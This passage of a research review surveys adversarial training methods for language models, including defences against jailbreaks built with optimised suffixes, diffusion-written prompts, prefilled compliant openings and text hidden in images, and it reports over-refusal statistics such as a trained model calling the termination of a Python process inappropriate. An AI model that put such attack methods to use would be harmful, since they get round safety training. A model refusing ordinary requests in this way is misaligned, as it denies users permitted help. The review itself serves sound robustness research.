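In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), Howe, Zajac and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes to recognise spam. They added ten random tokens to the end of each email, tried new ones until the model made a mistake, and put the emails that fooled it into the training data. They then attacked the models with optimised suffixes instead of random ones. The attack's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training for models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still near 70% after ten rounds for smaller models.

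This suggested that training on random text becomes more useful as models grow. The expanded 2025 version of the study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, reports more mixed effects of model size. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones but more computation, and their defences often transferred better to a new kind of attack. Without such training, larger models were not consistently more robust. The models trained on random suffixes learned to ignore them and classify the email correctly. A model that learned to ignore random text too broadly might try to answer a prompt made up only of random tokens, when it should say that the prompt makes no sense.

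### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues explain the past-tense failure by separating two sources of error. The search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may not cover the ways people phrase requests. Most earlier work improved the search. But a past-tense version of a prompt is not a small change to its embeddings, so even a perfect search around the original would probably miss it.

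Their method, distributional adversarial training, generates more varied prompts before the search begins. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, which makes it good at producing a reply to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can start with a reply and write prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, wrote 1,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. The objective is

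L = E_(y, x) [ max_δ ( log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(y_refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λ × L_KL

where y is a harmful reply, x is a prompt that the diffusion model wrote for it, and y_refusal is a refusal. L_KL penalises the model for changing its replies to ordinary prompts, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

A theorem supports the approach by limiting how much the average worst-case loss on the diffusion model's prompts can differ from that on real prompts. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the two sets of prompts differ by an average of ε (measured by total variation, which runs from 0 to 1), then the average worst-case losses differ by at most 2Mε. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at most 1. But Hu and colleagues did not measure ε, and the theorem assumes training on a plain sample of the diffusion model's output, whereas they kept only the 16 most effective prompts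 out of 1,000.

The models were tested on 100 other harmful behaviours. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. XSTest contains safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a model that answers a smaller share of them is over-refusing more.

| Training | Optimised suffixes succeeded | Scrambled text succeeded | Diffusion-written prompts succeeded | Any attack succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
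|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous changes only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

Training with continuous changes protected the model against suffixes and scrambled letters, neither of which appeared in training, but gave it almost no protection against naturally worded prompts from the diffusion model. Training on those prompts alone gave nearly the opposite pattern. Combining the two worked much better than either and caused no more over-refusal than continuous changes alone. For Qwen2.5-14B, training on both reduced the attacks' combined success rate from 100% to 18%. The share of safe prompts answered also fell, from 74.8% to 46.4%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 78.9% to 77.3%.

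Much of the improvement over earlier methods was on diffusion-written prompts, a kind the model had trained on, though for different behaviours. None of the tests used past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on such requests motivated the method. The results therefore show that broader training data protects against a broader range of inputs, but not that the method solves the past-tense problem.

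Hu and colleagues also found that the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The model resisted 78% of diffusion-written attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and 39% after training on the 16 least effective, with similar levels of over-refusal. With just one effective prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46%. Training a model on odd inputs it already handles well may likewise do little to improve it.

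### Adversarial self-distillation

These methods train the model towards one fixed refusal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, instead use the model's own response to the unaltered request as the target. Like the method that trained on the payphone question, theirs compares two copies of one model:

1. Automated attacks search for altered prompts that get a harmful reply from the current model.
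2. The "student" copy receives an altered prompt and writes a reply.
3. The frozen "teacher" copy receives the original request, which it would refuse, and gives its probabilities for each next token in the student's reply.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, but only for replies that a separate judge considers harmful.

The loss measures how far the two copies' next-token probabilities diverge, as in the payphone method, but groups all tokens outside the teacher's 100 most likely into one. The researchers also apply this loss to harmless prompts, where both copies see the same text, to limit changes to the student's ordinary replies. They then attack the updated model and repeat the process. After four rounds on Qwen2.5-14B, the number of successful altered prompts they kept for training fell from 5,784 to 11.

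Because the student writes its own replies, it gets feedback even after it has begun to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show that the student's and teacher's chances of ending in a refusal after some opening words differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the total expected divergence between the two models after those words. If K is 0.02, the chances differ by at most 0.1. If K is 2 or more, the bound is uninformative, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound is also useful only if the teacher would go on to refuse after those words.

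They tested their models and the released models of Hu and colleagues with one set of attacks:

| Model | Any attack succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Distributional training | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Distributional training, then self-distillation | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
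| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Distributional training | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| Self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

The distributionally trained Qwen model did worse here than in its developers' own test, where attacks succeeded on 18% of behaviours. This was mainly because one attack was more effective in this version of the test. Each result comes from a single training run.

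Self-distillation gave better protection on both models. On Llama it caused no more over-refusal than distributional training, but on Qwen it caused severe over-refusal. Of the 250 safe prompts, the original Qwen model fully or partly refused 40 and the trained model 170. Refusals rose from 8% to 68% for words with a harmless second meaning and from 4% to 64% for figurative language. For example, the trained model called it inappropriate to terminate a Python process, then gave the commands for doing so. It seems to have become more sensitive to words such as "kill" as well as to harmful intent. In a one-round training experiment on Llama, removing the harmless prompts from the training made the model refuse every safe prompt.

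The fixed refusal also had a drawback. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies to harmful requests from the distributionally trained Qwen model, 99.66% were identical. When they supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly and often broke down into repeated tokens, while the self-distilled model still sometimes recovered and refused. With Llama, the distributionally trained model refused more often than the self-distilled one after such an opening (16% versus 6%). Still, the Qwen result suggests a risk in abstention training that always uses the words "I don't know", because a model might learn to begin replies with that phrase without learning to stop once it has started inventing an answer.

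### Harmless changes of wording and format

Users also change prompts without hostile intent. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared ways of making models less sensitive to such changes in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Each dataset had several templates that expressed the same task with different wording or structure. They scored the outputs with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

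After training with one template per dataset, Llama 3.2 1B scored about 0.63 on unfamiliar tasks with the best test template and 0.21 with the worst. Training with many templates raised the worst score to 0.36, and raised Qwen3-0.6B's worst score from 0.31 to 0.45. But with every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance, and several methods lowered the worst score for Llama 3.1 8B.

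The best results usually came from putting only one template in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update. When a batch contained every template for an example, the templates pulled 57–64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions. Mixing templates this way made scores more consistent across templates, but mainly by lowering the best score.

Methods that reward consistency directly added little. One of them, PPCL, minimises

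L = λ₁ × L_original + λ₂ × L_paraphrase + λ₃ × JSD

where L_original and L_paraphrase are the usual losses for two versions of a prompt, JSD measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between them, and the λs are weights. For both Llama models, PPCL achieved the lowest divergence of any method on data like its training data, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN, which pulls together the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts, worked as intended when the correct answer followed the prompt, but made little difference for the prompt alone.

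Even perfect consistency would not prevent hallucination. JSD is zero if a model gives the same wrong birthday for both versions of a question. Training for consistency can reduce errors that depend on wording, but it gives the model no reason to abstain when its answer is consistently wrong. (The "input sequence variations" in Maloyan's thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) are hostile ones, such as instructions hidden in a text, and its main defences are filters and committees of models, not training.)

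### Effects on untrained tasks

Unlike FreeLB, the recent methods for chat models have not clearly improved performance on ordinary tasks. In the tests by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, both kinds of training slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU. These scores count every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so ordinary errors did not fall. However, training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to train it to check its facts, so these results are only weak evidence against the broader proposal.

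Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that these tests often compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model can score well even if it would refuse the same question in conversation. After training with continuous changes, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell only from 60.3 to 56.7, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of open conversation scored out of 10, fell from 7.3 to 5.5.

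Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result from a different kind of adversarial training. In *Loyal Agents*, they trained models to negotiate and make decisions on a user's behalf. In the negotiations, another language model tried to infer the user's private information from each reply. The reward was the usefulness of the reply minus half the share of private information it leaked. In the decision tasks, the model had to choose correctly despite manipulated evidence and support its reasons with genuine evidence. This method is adversarial in a looser sense, because the opponent did not learn during training and the method did not search for a worst-case δ.

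After this training, Qwen3-4B scored 3.71 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that were not part of the training. It also gained 2.60 points on harder mathematics problems, 2.35 on a test of story understanding, and 3.33 on AIME, or one extra problem out of 30. Huang and colleagues tested only one model and one training run, and conclude only that the training did no visible harm. They compared the trained model with the original, so any real gain could have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the opponent. Training the same model on GSM8K instead improved its mathematics but made it worse at protecting information and resisting manipulation.

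Huang and colleagues also came closer than the others to measuring hallucination. In the decision tasks, the average support for Qwen3-4B's stated reasons rose from 62% to 91%. Part of this increase came from giving fewer reasons, which is one way to avoid unsupported claims, but the models also chose better evidence. In the negotiations, the researchers checked 500 replies from each original and trained model for false or misleading statements. At most 3.1% of replies contained them, and the rates were similar before and after training.

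## Experiments that train on misleading or irrelevant context

If a model repeats a false date from a passage or an earlier message, its answer is a hallucination. Experiments on misleading context therefore measure robustness and hallucination together, unlike most experiments on refusing harmful requests. The misleading-context experiments provide little evidence about how models handle nonsensical inputs, because nearly all their questions have correct answers and the training never rewards a model for abstaining.

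### Adaptive adversarial training for retrieval

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The search sometimes returns the wrong ones. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, distinguished three kinds of bad passage, which they called noise:

- *Relevant noise* is on the right topic but does not contain the answer.
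- *Irrelevant noise* comes from a search for a different question.
- *Counterfactual noise* contained the right answer until the researchers replaced it with a wrong one.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4,500 factual questions. Each question had four versions, one with only a correct passage and three that added one kind of noise to a correct passage. At each step, the method computes the loss on all four versions and trains mainly on the one with the largest loss. This is the min-max objective with a choice of four real texts instead of a search through embeddings. The loss is

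L = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

where L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest of the four losses. If the four are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.4, L is 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.2², or about 1.54. The squared term penalises the model for handling one version much better than another. An additional loss trains it to identify the kind of noise.

The method mostly selected relevant and counterfactual noise. Without the squared term, accuracy with irrelevant noise fell from 82.7% to 79.9%, probably because the model was trained on too little of it. The table shows how often the answers exactly matched the correct ones.

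| Training | Correct passage only | With irrelevant noise | With relevant noise | With counterfactual noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 38.4% |
| Correct passages only | 74.0% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| All four versions | 80.2% | 81.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Worst version at each step | 83.1% | 82.7% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

Training on all four versions raised average accuracy by 10 points over training on correct passages only, and choosing the worst version added another 2.5, so most of the benefit came from variety. Accuracy also rose when the model received only a correct passage, which seems to support the claim that training on odd inputs reduces ordinary errors. However, the methods that used noise also trained the model on several versions of each question, and this extra training may explain some of the gain.

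After training, counterfactual noise lowered the model's score by only 1 point, even though the false passage contradicted the true one and the text might not show which was right. Fang and colleagues found that the trained model's internal activity clearly separated counterfactual passages from the others. The model may have compared the passages with what it already knew, or learned to recognise traces of the automatic replacement, which a passage with a genuine mistake would lack. Every test also included a correct passage, so the model never had to notice that the answer was missing, which Trust-Align's abstention training requires.

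### Earlier mistakes in a conversation

Earlier turns in a conversation can also mislead a model that handles images and text. *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Multi-modal Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning* (Park, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an earlier exchange contained the word "red", and the open model LLaVA then wrongly said the person in the image had red hair.

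Adversarial instruction tuning puts misleading exchanges before ordinary training questions and trains the model to answer the ordinary questions correctly anyway. An automated search found such exchanges by having a second model write questions about each image. The search added random noise to the embeddings of that model's instructions and kept the changes that produced the questions that most disrupted LLaVA's next answer.

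The loss has to exclude the answers in the misleading exchanges, or the model learns to produce them. Even without a misleading exchange, accuracy on IconQA, a set of questions about diagrams, was 32.8% when the loss included those answers and 47.2% when it excluded them.

Misleading exchanges reduced LLaVA's accuracy on three sets of questions about images by an average of 13.1% of its original value, and its caption scores by 21.0%. After adversarial instruction tuning, the reductions were 5.4% and 1.4%. Most of the test sets resembled the training data, but the training did not use WHOOPS, a set of images that defy common sense. On WHOOPS, caption scores fell by about 12% before the tuning and 1% after it.

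The protection extended to unfamiliar images, but another test by Park and colleagues suggests that protection against one type of hallucination may not carry over to another. They tested a version of MiniGPT-4 that other researchers had trained not to describe objects that aren't in an image. Misleading exchanges reduced this version's accuracy on IconQA by 38% and its caption scores on WHOOPS by 51%, compared with 40% and 46% for the original MiniGPT-4.

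### Subtracting a less factual model

Adversarial fine-tuning can also make a model worse on purpose. Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B to give false answers, even after small changes to its embeddings that made those answers less likely. They then used this "factually weaker" model to correct the chat version of Llama 2, which they did not retrain. Each possible next token v gets the score

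F(v) = ln p(v) − λ × ln p_weak(v)

where p and p_weak are the probabilities from the chat model and the weaker model, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Only tokens that the chat model considers reasonably likely are eligible, so the subtraction cannot promote an absurd one.

One test question was when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The right answer is 1995, and a common wrong answer is 1986. Suppose that after "19" the chat model gives "8" a probability of 50% and "9" a probability of 40%, while the weaker model gives them 80% and 10% (these figures are invented). With λ = 1, "8" scores ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 = −0.47 and "9" scores ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 = 1.39, so the system picks "9".

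| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 37.6% | 46.5% | 23.5% |
| Weaker model trained without changes to embeddings | 46.3% | 50.9% | 26.2% |
| Weaker model trained with random changes | 38.3% | 50.9% | 26.3% |
| Weaker model trained with adversarial changes | 50.1% | 51.2% | 26.6% |

Adversarial changes helped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, but made almost no difference on the two tests of factual recall. Sheng and colleagues also chose the best training data and size of change separately for each test, which probably makes the results look better than they should. Random changes did not help, which gives some support to the idea that adversarial examples and ordinary hallucinations are related. However, the adversarial training made the trained model less truthful, so the experiment does not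 show that such training makes the trained model more truthful.

### Training on bad guidance only

A model can resist misleading material by judging it or by ignoring all supplied material, and a test with only misleading material does not show which the model did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, therefore tested models with both good and bad workflows, or step-by-step plans for a task. In one problem, the model had to count the rearrangements of six numbers that restore the original arrangement when repeated six times. This means that the rearrangement's order, the smallest number of repetitions that restores the original arrangement, must divide 6. The workflow began correctly, then replaced "divides 6" with "equals 6".

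Each task came with no workflow, a good one, a bad one, a partial one that stopped after some good steps, or a mixed one that continued with bad steps. The researchers compared the scores as follows:

- *Utilisation* is the score with a good workflow minus the score with none.
- *Robustness* is the score with a bad workflow minus the score with none, so zero means that bad guidance does no harm.
- *Recovery* has two measures. One is the partial score minus the good score, which shows what happens when guidance stops. The other is the mixed score minus the partial score, which shows what happens when guidance turns bad.

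The first tests covered Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 on mathematics, programming, web search and office automation. Bad workflows lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model and task, while good ones raised it in eight. In mathematics, Gemini's score fell from 76.7% without a workflow to 33.3% with a bad one.

Wang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on bad workflows only. Qwen3-4B practised mathematics, and Qwen3.5-9B practised buying products that met a customer's requirements in a simulated shop called WebShop. The supervised loss was

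L = −E_x [ ln π(τ⁺ | x, W_bad) ]

where x is a task, W_bad is its bad workflow, τ⁺ is a successful solution or series of actions, and π is the model's probability of producing it. A model that rejects only bad workflows and a model that ignores every workflow can have exactly the same loss, because the formula contains no good workflows. After this stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, again with bad workflows only, and rewarded success at the task.

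| Training | No workflow | Good | Bad | Utilisation | Robustness | Recovery when guidance stops | Recovery when it turns bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: none | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% | +13.3 | −20.0 | +1.1 | −14.4 |
| AIME: supervised | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | −3.3 | −6.7 | +4.4 | −4.4 |
| AIME: supervised, then reinforcement | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% | +6.7 | −16.7 | −6.7 | +1.1 |
| WebShop: none | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% | +10.4 | −9.8 | −2.9 | −0.1 |
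| WebShop: supervised | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% | +2.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| WebShop: supervised, then reinforcement | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% | +2.8 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

Supervised training seems mostly to have taught the models to ignore workflows. A model that ignored them completely would score the same with good and bad ones. On 500 WebShop test tasks, the gap between scores with good and bad workflows shrank from 20.2 points to 3.4. Some of the reduced use of workflows may be harmless, because the model had become better at shopping without help and had less to gain from a good plan. But its score with a good workflow also fell by 2 points.

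On AIME, reinforcement learning regained 10 points of utilisation and lost 10 points of robustness. This looks more like the model relying on workflows in general again than judging them better. The test has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to three problems. An alternative reward, which subtracted the model's average success without a workflow, gave +10.0 for utilisation and −10.0 for robustness on AIME, and +4.4 and +1.8 on WebShop. These results are better on both measures, but partly because the models scored lower without a workflow.

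Recovery on AIME improved more clearly. When guidance turned bad, the original model lost 14.4 points, while the fully trained one gained 1.1. About half of this change came from scores with mixed workflows rising from 66.7% to 74.4%. The other half came from scores with partial workflows falling, because the trained model benefited less from the good steps.

Both models also improved when they had no workflow. Training on bad guidance may have reduced ordinary errors, but the models may also have improved because supervised training included successful solutions, which in mathematics came from the larger Qwen3-8B. The study did not include a comparison model trained on the same solutions without the bad workflows, so it is unclear whether the workflows contributed.

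### From workflows to colleagues and memories

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of unreliable information. In one experiment, four copies of the mathematics model worked together on the AIME problems, with five attempts at each. Copies of the original model corrected two wrong answers after reading the others' messages, and changed two right answers to wrong ones. After supervised training, they corrected 11 and made one right answer wrong, and the success rate rose from 18.0% to 22.7%. Reinforcement learning undid most of this gain, with five corrections, three changes from right to wrong and a success rate of 18.7%.

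In another experiment, the shopping model answered questions about past work from a short written memory and could check an archive. With a correct memory, accuracy was 95.6% before training and 94.4% after both stages. When the memory contained one false detail, accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 13.3%, or from 9 to 12 right answers in 90 attempts. With the false memory, the model consulted the archive in 74.4% of attempts, up from 65.6%, but still usually gave a wrong answer, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

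The evidence is weaker still for nonsensical inputs. When the researchers built the workflows for the larger models, they rejected bad guidance that was vague, off-topic or impossible because they wanted plausible mistakes. Success on their test therefore does not show that a model would recognise an absurd instruction.

### Training on good and bad guidance together

If the training data include good guidance, a model can no longer succeed by distrusting everything. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions, each with no hint, a correct hint, a misleading hint or irrelevant text. The hints imitated sources such as answer keys, search results and forum replies. Misleading hints affected even strong models, turning 10.5% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 12.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's into wrong ones.

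For training, they used separate questions and direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one:

L = −ln σ( β × ln[π(r⁺ | z) / π₀(r⁺ | z)] − β × ln[π(r⁻ | z) / π₀(r⁻ | z)] )

Here z is the prompt, r⁺ is a correct reply, r⁻ is a wrong reply that followed a misleading hint, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained and original models, β is a weight, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. One version of the training used only prompts with misleading hints. The other, called SCOPE, used the same pairs of replies with equal shares of all four kinds of prompt.

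| Model and training | No hint | Correct hint | Misleading hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B: none | 69.5% | 78.5% | 54.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: misleading hints only | 70.9% | 56.4% | 63.3% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B: all four kinds | 72.0% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B: none | 94.5% | 98.1% | 62.5% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-4B: misleading hints only | 91.7% | 95.4% | 80.5% | 92.5% |
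| Qwen3-4B: all four kinds | 95.0% | 98.1% | 80.7% | 94.3% |

After training on misleading hints only, Llama did worse with a correct hint than with no hint. It had learned to avoid the answers that hints suggested. If it had learned to ignore hints instead, its accuracy would have stayed at about 71%. Qwen did not develop this problem, although its accuracy without hints fell by 2.8 points. When trained on all four kinds of prompt, both models resisted misleading hints about as well as they did after training on misleading hints only, and they still benefited from correct ones. Each result comes from one training run, but the large difference for Llama suggests that a model can learn to resist misleading hints without losing the benefit of correct ones.

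In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used debates about trivia to train some models only to resist wrong arguments and others to also accept right ones. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the accuracy of the original Llama 3.1 70B fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After training to do both, it stayed at about 73%. Models trained only to resist also kept their answers, but their accuracy before the challenge averaged just 43.9% and varied greatly across three training runs.

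Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the balanced model change its answer. It switched when it gave the suggested answer a high probability and its current answer a low one, and the other speaker's apparent confidence mattered much less. This is a sensible way to judge suggestions on familiar questions, but it offers little protection on unfamiliar ones, such as an obscure person's birthday, because the model has no good estimate of its own to compare with the suggestion.

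## Tests of whether robustness and hallucination change together

If fragility and hallucination have a common cause, reducing one should also reduce the other. Most training experiments so far measured only the failure they trained against, but a few studies intervened on one failure and measured the other. The robustness failure in these studies was usually susceptibility to jailbreaks or adversarial images. Sometimes both failures became rarer, and sometimes one became rarer while the other became more common.

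### A shared theory of jailbreaks and hallucinations

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, argue that the two failures have the same underlying structure. They describe a jailbreak as a search for an input that makes a harmful reply y\* likely, with the loss

L_jailbreak = −ln p(y\* | input)

They describe a hallucination as misplaced attention, with the loss

L_hallucination = Σ_i ( −ln A_it + λ × Σ_(j≠t) ln A_ij )

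As in Yao and colleagues' theorem, A_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The target position t is fixed in advance, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises attention to other positions. Lowering this loss concentrates attention on t, but the formula has no term that measures truth. If position t held the right answer, lowering the loss would probably make the reply more accurate.

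Their proposition about losses is that the two approach the same value under three conditions:

- Attention to every position other than t shrinks to nothing relative to attention to t.
- The logit of every token other than the target (its raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities) shrinks to nothing relative to the target's logit.
- λ shrinks to zero much faster than those logit ratios do.

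These conditions assume most of the result, because they describe an attention shift and an attack that have already succeeded. −ln p is close to 0 whenever p is close to 1, whether p is the probability of a harmful reply, a false birthday or a correct answer. The proof also assumes the equality it is supposed to establish, because it sets the difference between the two losses to zero and then solves for the attention weights that would make that true.

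Even under these conditions, the losses need not be equal. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the target's logit is 10 and all the other logits are 0. The condition on logits holds perfectly, but the target's probability is only 41%, which gives a jailbreak loss of about 0.9. The hallucination loss can still go to 0.

Jin and colleagues' other proposition is that the gradients of the two losses align when λ is large, whereas the proposition about the losses themselves needs λ to be close to zero. They argue that the gradients align because both contain a term for how a change in the input redistributes attention. But almost any loss that depends on a transformer's output has such a term in its gradient, including the loss for a true answer.

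Jin and colleagues tested the propositions on two open vision-language models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, using 50 of Yao and colleagues' common-sense questions, with image inputs switched off. Both losses fell over 80 steps, but each search was designed to lower its own loss. The gradients were very similar, with a cosine similarity for MiniGPT-4 of 0.934 at λ = 0.1 and 0.968 at λ = 100. The similarity was already high at the smaller λ, where the proposition about gradients does not apply. They did not compare these gradients with the gradient for a correct answer, which might have been just as similar.

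### Using each remedy on the other failure

Jin and colleagues provide more useful evidence by testing hallucination remedies on jailbreaks and jailbreak defences on hallucinations. Both hallucination remedies change how the model picks its next token. OPERA penalises continuations that rely too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and VCD compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted copy. Both jailbreak defences are prompts. Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness and to write out its thoughts before replying, while AdaShield-Static instructs it to check the image carefully for anything harmful.

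HallusionBench tests whether models correctly answer questions about images, including optical illusions. FigStep is an attack that puts a harmful request into an image as text.

| Remedy | HallusionBench correct, LLaVA-1.5 | HallusionBench correct, MiniGPT-4 | FigStep succeeded, LLaVA-1.5 | FigStep succeeded, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA (for hallucination) | 42.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 27.4% |
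| VCD (for hallucination) | 35.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization (for jailbreaks) | 32.4% | 30.4% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
| AdaShield-Static (for jailbreaks) | 30.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |

All four remedies reduced both failures on both models, and another hallucination test and another attack gave similar results. VCD even blocked more FigStep attacks than Goal Prioritization did.

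The improvement could have simpler explanations than a common cause. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing should get about half right. The starting scores were only 15–20%, so many replies probably failed for another reason, such as not giving a clear answer. A prompt that asks for thoughts and then a final response could fix this without making the model better at judging images. Testing an equally long prompt that did not mention safety would have shown whether the safety instructions mattered.

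The drop in successful attacks is also hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues did not report whether the models still answered harmless requests. The remedies may have made the models more cautious in general, or worse at following instructions in images. None of the remedies involved training, so the cross-tests provide only indirect evidence on whether training against one failure would reduce the other.

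### Image encoders trained on adversarial images

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied training in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built versions of LLaVA with different image encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers for the language model. The usual encoder is CLIP. Other researchers made FARE and Sim-CLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images while keeping its outputs close to the original's. Malik and colleagues preferred AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained from the start on adversarial images and captions from the web.

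They measured hallucination with POPE, which asks whether a given object is in an image. According to *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which tests one uncertainty-based detector on both hallucinations and adversarial images, the hardest POPE questions ask about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image. For example, a question might ask about a fork when the image shows a plate but no fork.

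Adversarial images can cause hallucinations on this test. In *ORCA* (2025), the model mPLUG-Owl had 50% accuracy and an F1 of 66.67% on adversarial images for two of the three question sets. A model that answered "yes" to every question would get exactly these scores. With ORCA, a reasoning procedure added around the existing model, accuracy rose to 87.7% and 81.3%. But the attacks had caused these hallucinations, so the results don't cover hallucinations about normal images.

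The table gives Malik and colleagues' results on normal images from POPE. It also gives average accuracy, with and without a strong attack, on four other sets of questions about images.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | POPE, mean F1 | Other questions, normal images | Other questions, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.35 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 74.33 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 77.06 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
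| AdvXLCLIP-L | 83.42 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of the rest of the model | 84.80 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training for robustness improves a model's grounding in the image. This is true only in comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP. The ordinary CLIP encoder, which had no robustness to the attack, had the best POPE score.

A lower F1 doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, however, because F1 also falls when a model misses an object that is there. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so the two error rates can be calculated from F1 and the accuracies in the paper's appendix. If those accuracies and the F1 scores describe the same models, the model reported an object in roughly 6–8% of questions about absent ones with all three CLIP-based encoders. It missed about 19% of the objects that were present with CLIP, and about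 35% with FARE and Sim-CLIP. Robust fine-tuning of the encoder therefore seems mainly to have made the model's vision worse, which also fits its lower accuracy on other questions about normal images.

The last row of the table is better evidence that robustness and grounding can improve together. Malik and colleagues kept the robust encoder fixed and trained the language model, and the layer connecting it to the encoder, on adversarial images. Accuracy under attack rose by 4.3 percentage points and the POPE score by 1.4, although accuracy on other questions about normal images fell by 2.4.

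With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training reduced accuracy on normal images from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack remained at zero. Training on inputs that the encoder could not represent properly thus increased errors on normal images without improving robustness.

In another experiment, adding CLIP to a robust encoder raised POPE accuracy from 83.2% to 87.2%. But average performance on captioning and text-reading tasks under attack fell from 43.5 to 8.0, almost as low as with CLIP alone. The language model evidently used the finer detail from CLIP, which is fragile, and the attack also worked through CLIP.

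Malik and colleagues also tested jailbreaks by pairing adversarial images with about 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text. Under the weakest attack, the model gave 573 toxic replies with CLIP, 274 with FARE and 196 with the fully adversarially trained version. None of these encoders was trained against jailbreaks, so robustness to altered images transferred to another kind of attack. FARE made the model more resistant to these jailbreaks but worse on POPE, whereas Jin and colleagues' remedies had improved both. Under the strongest attack, however, the model gave more toxic replies with FARE (626) than with CLIP (541).

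### When truthfulness weakens refusals

Inspired by Jin and colleagues' results, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar link in a text-only model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, they found that making the model more truthful made it easier to jailbreak.

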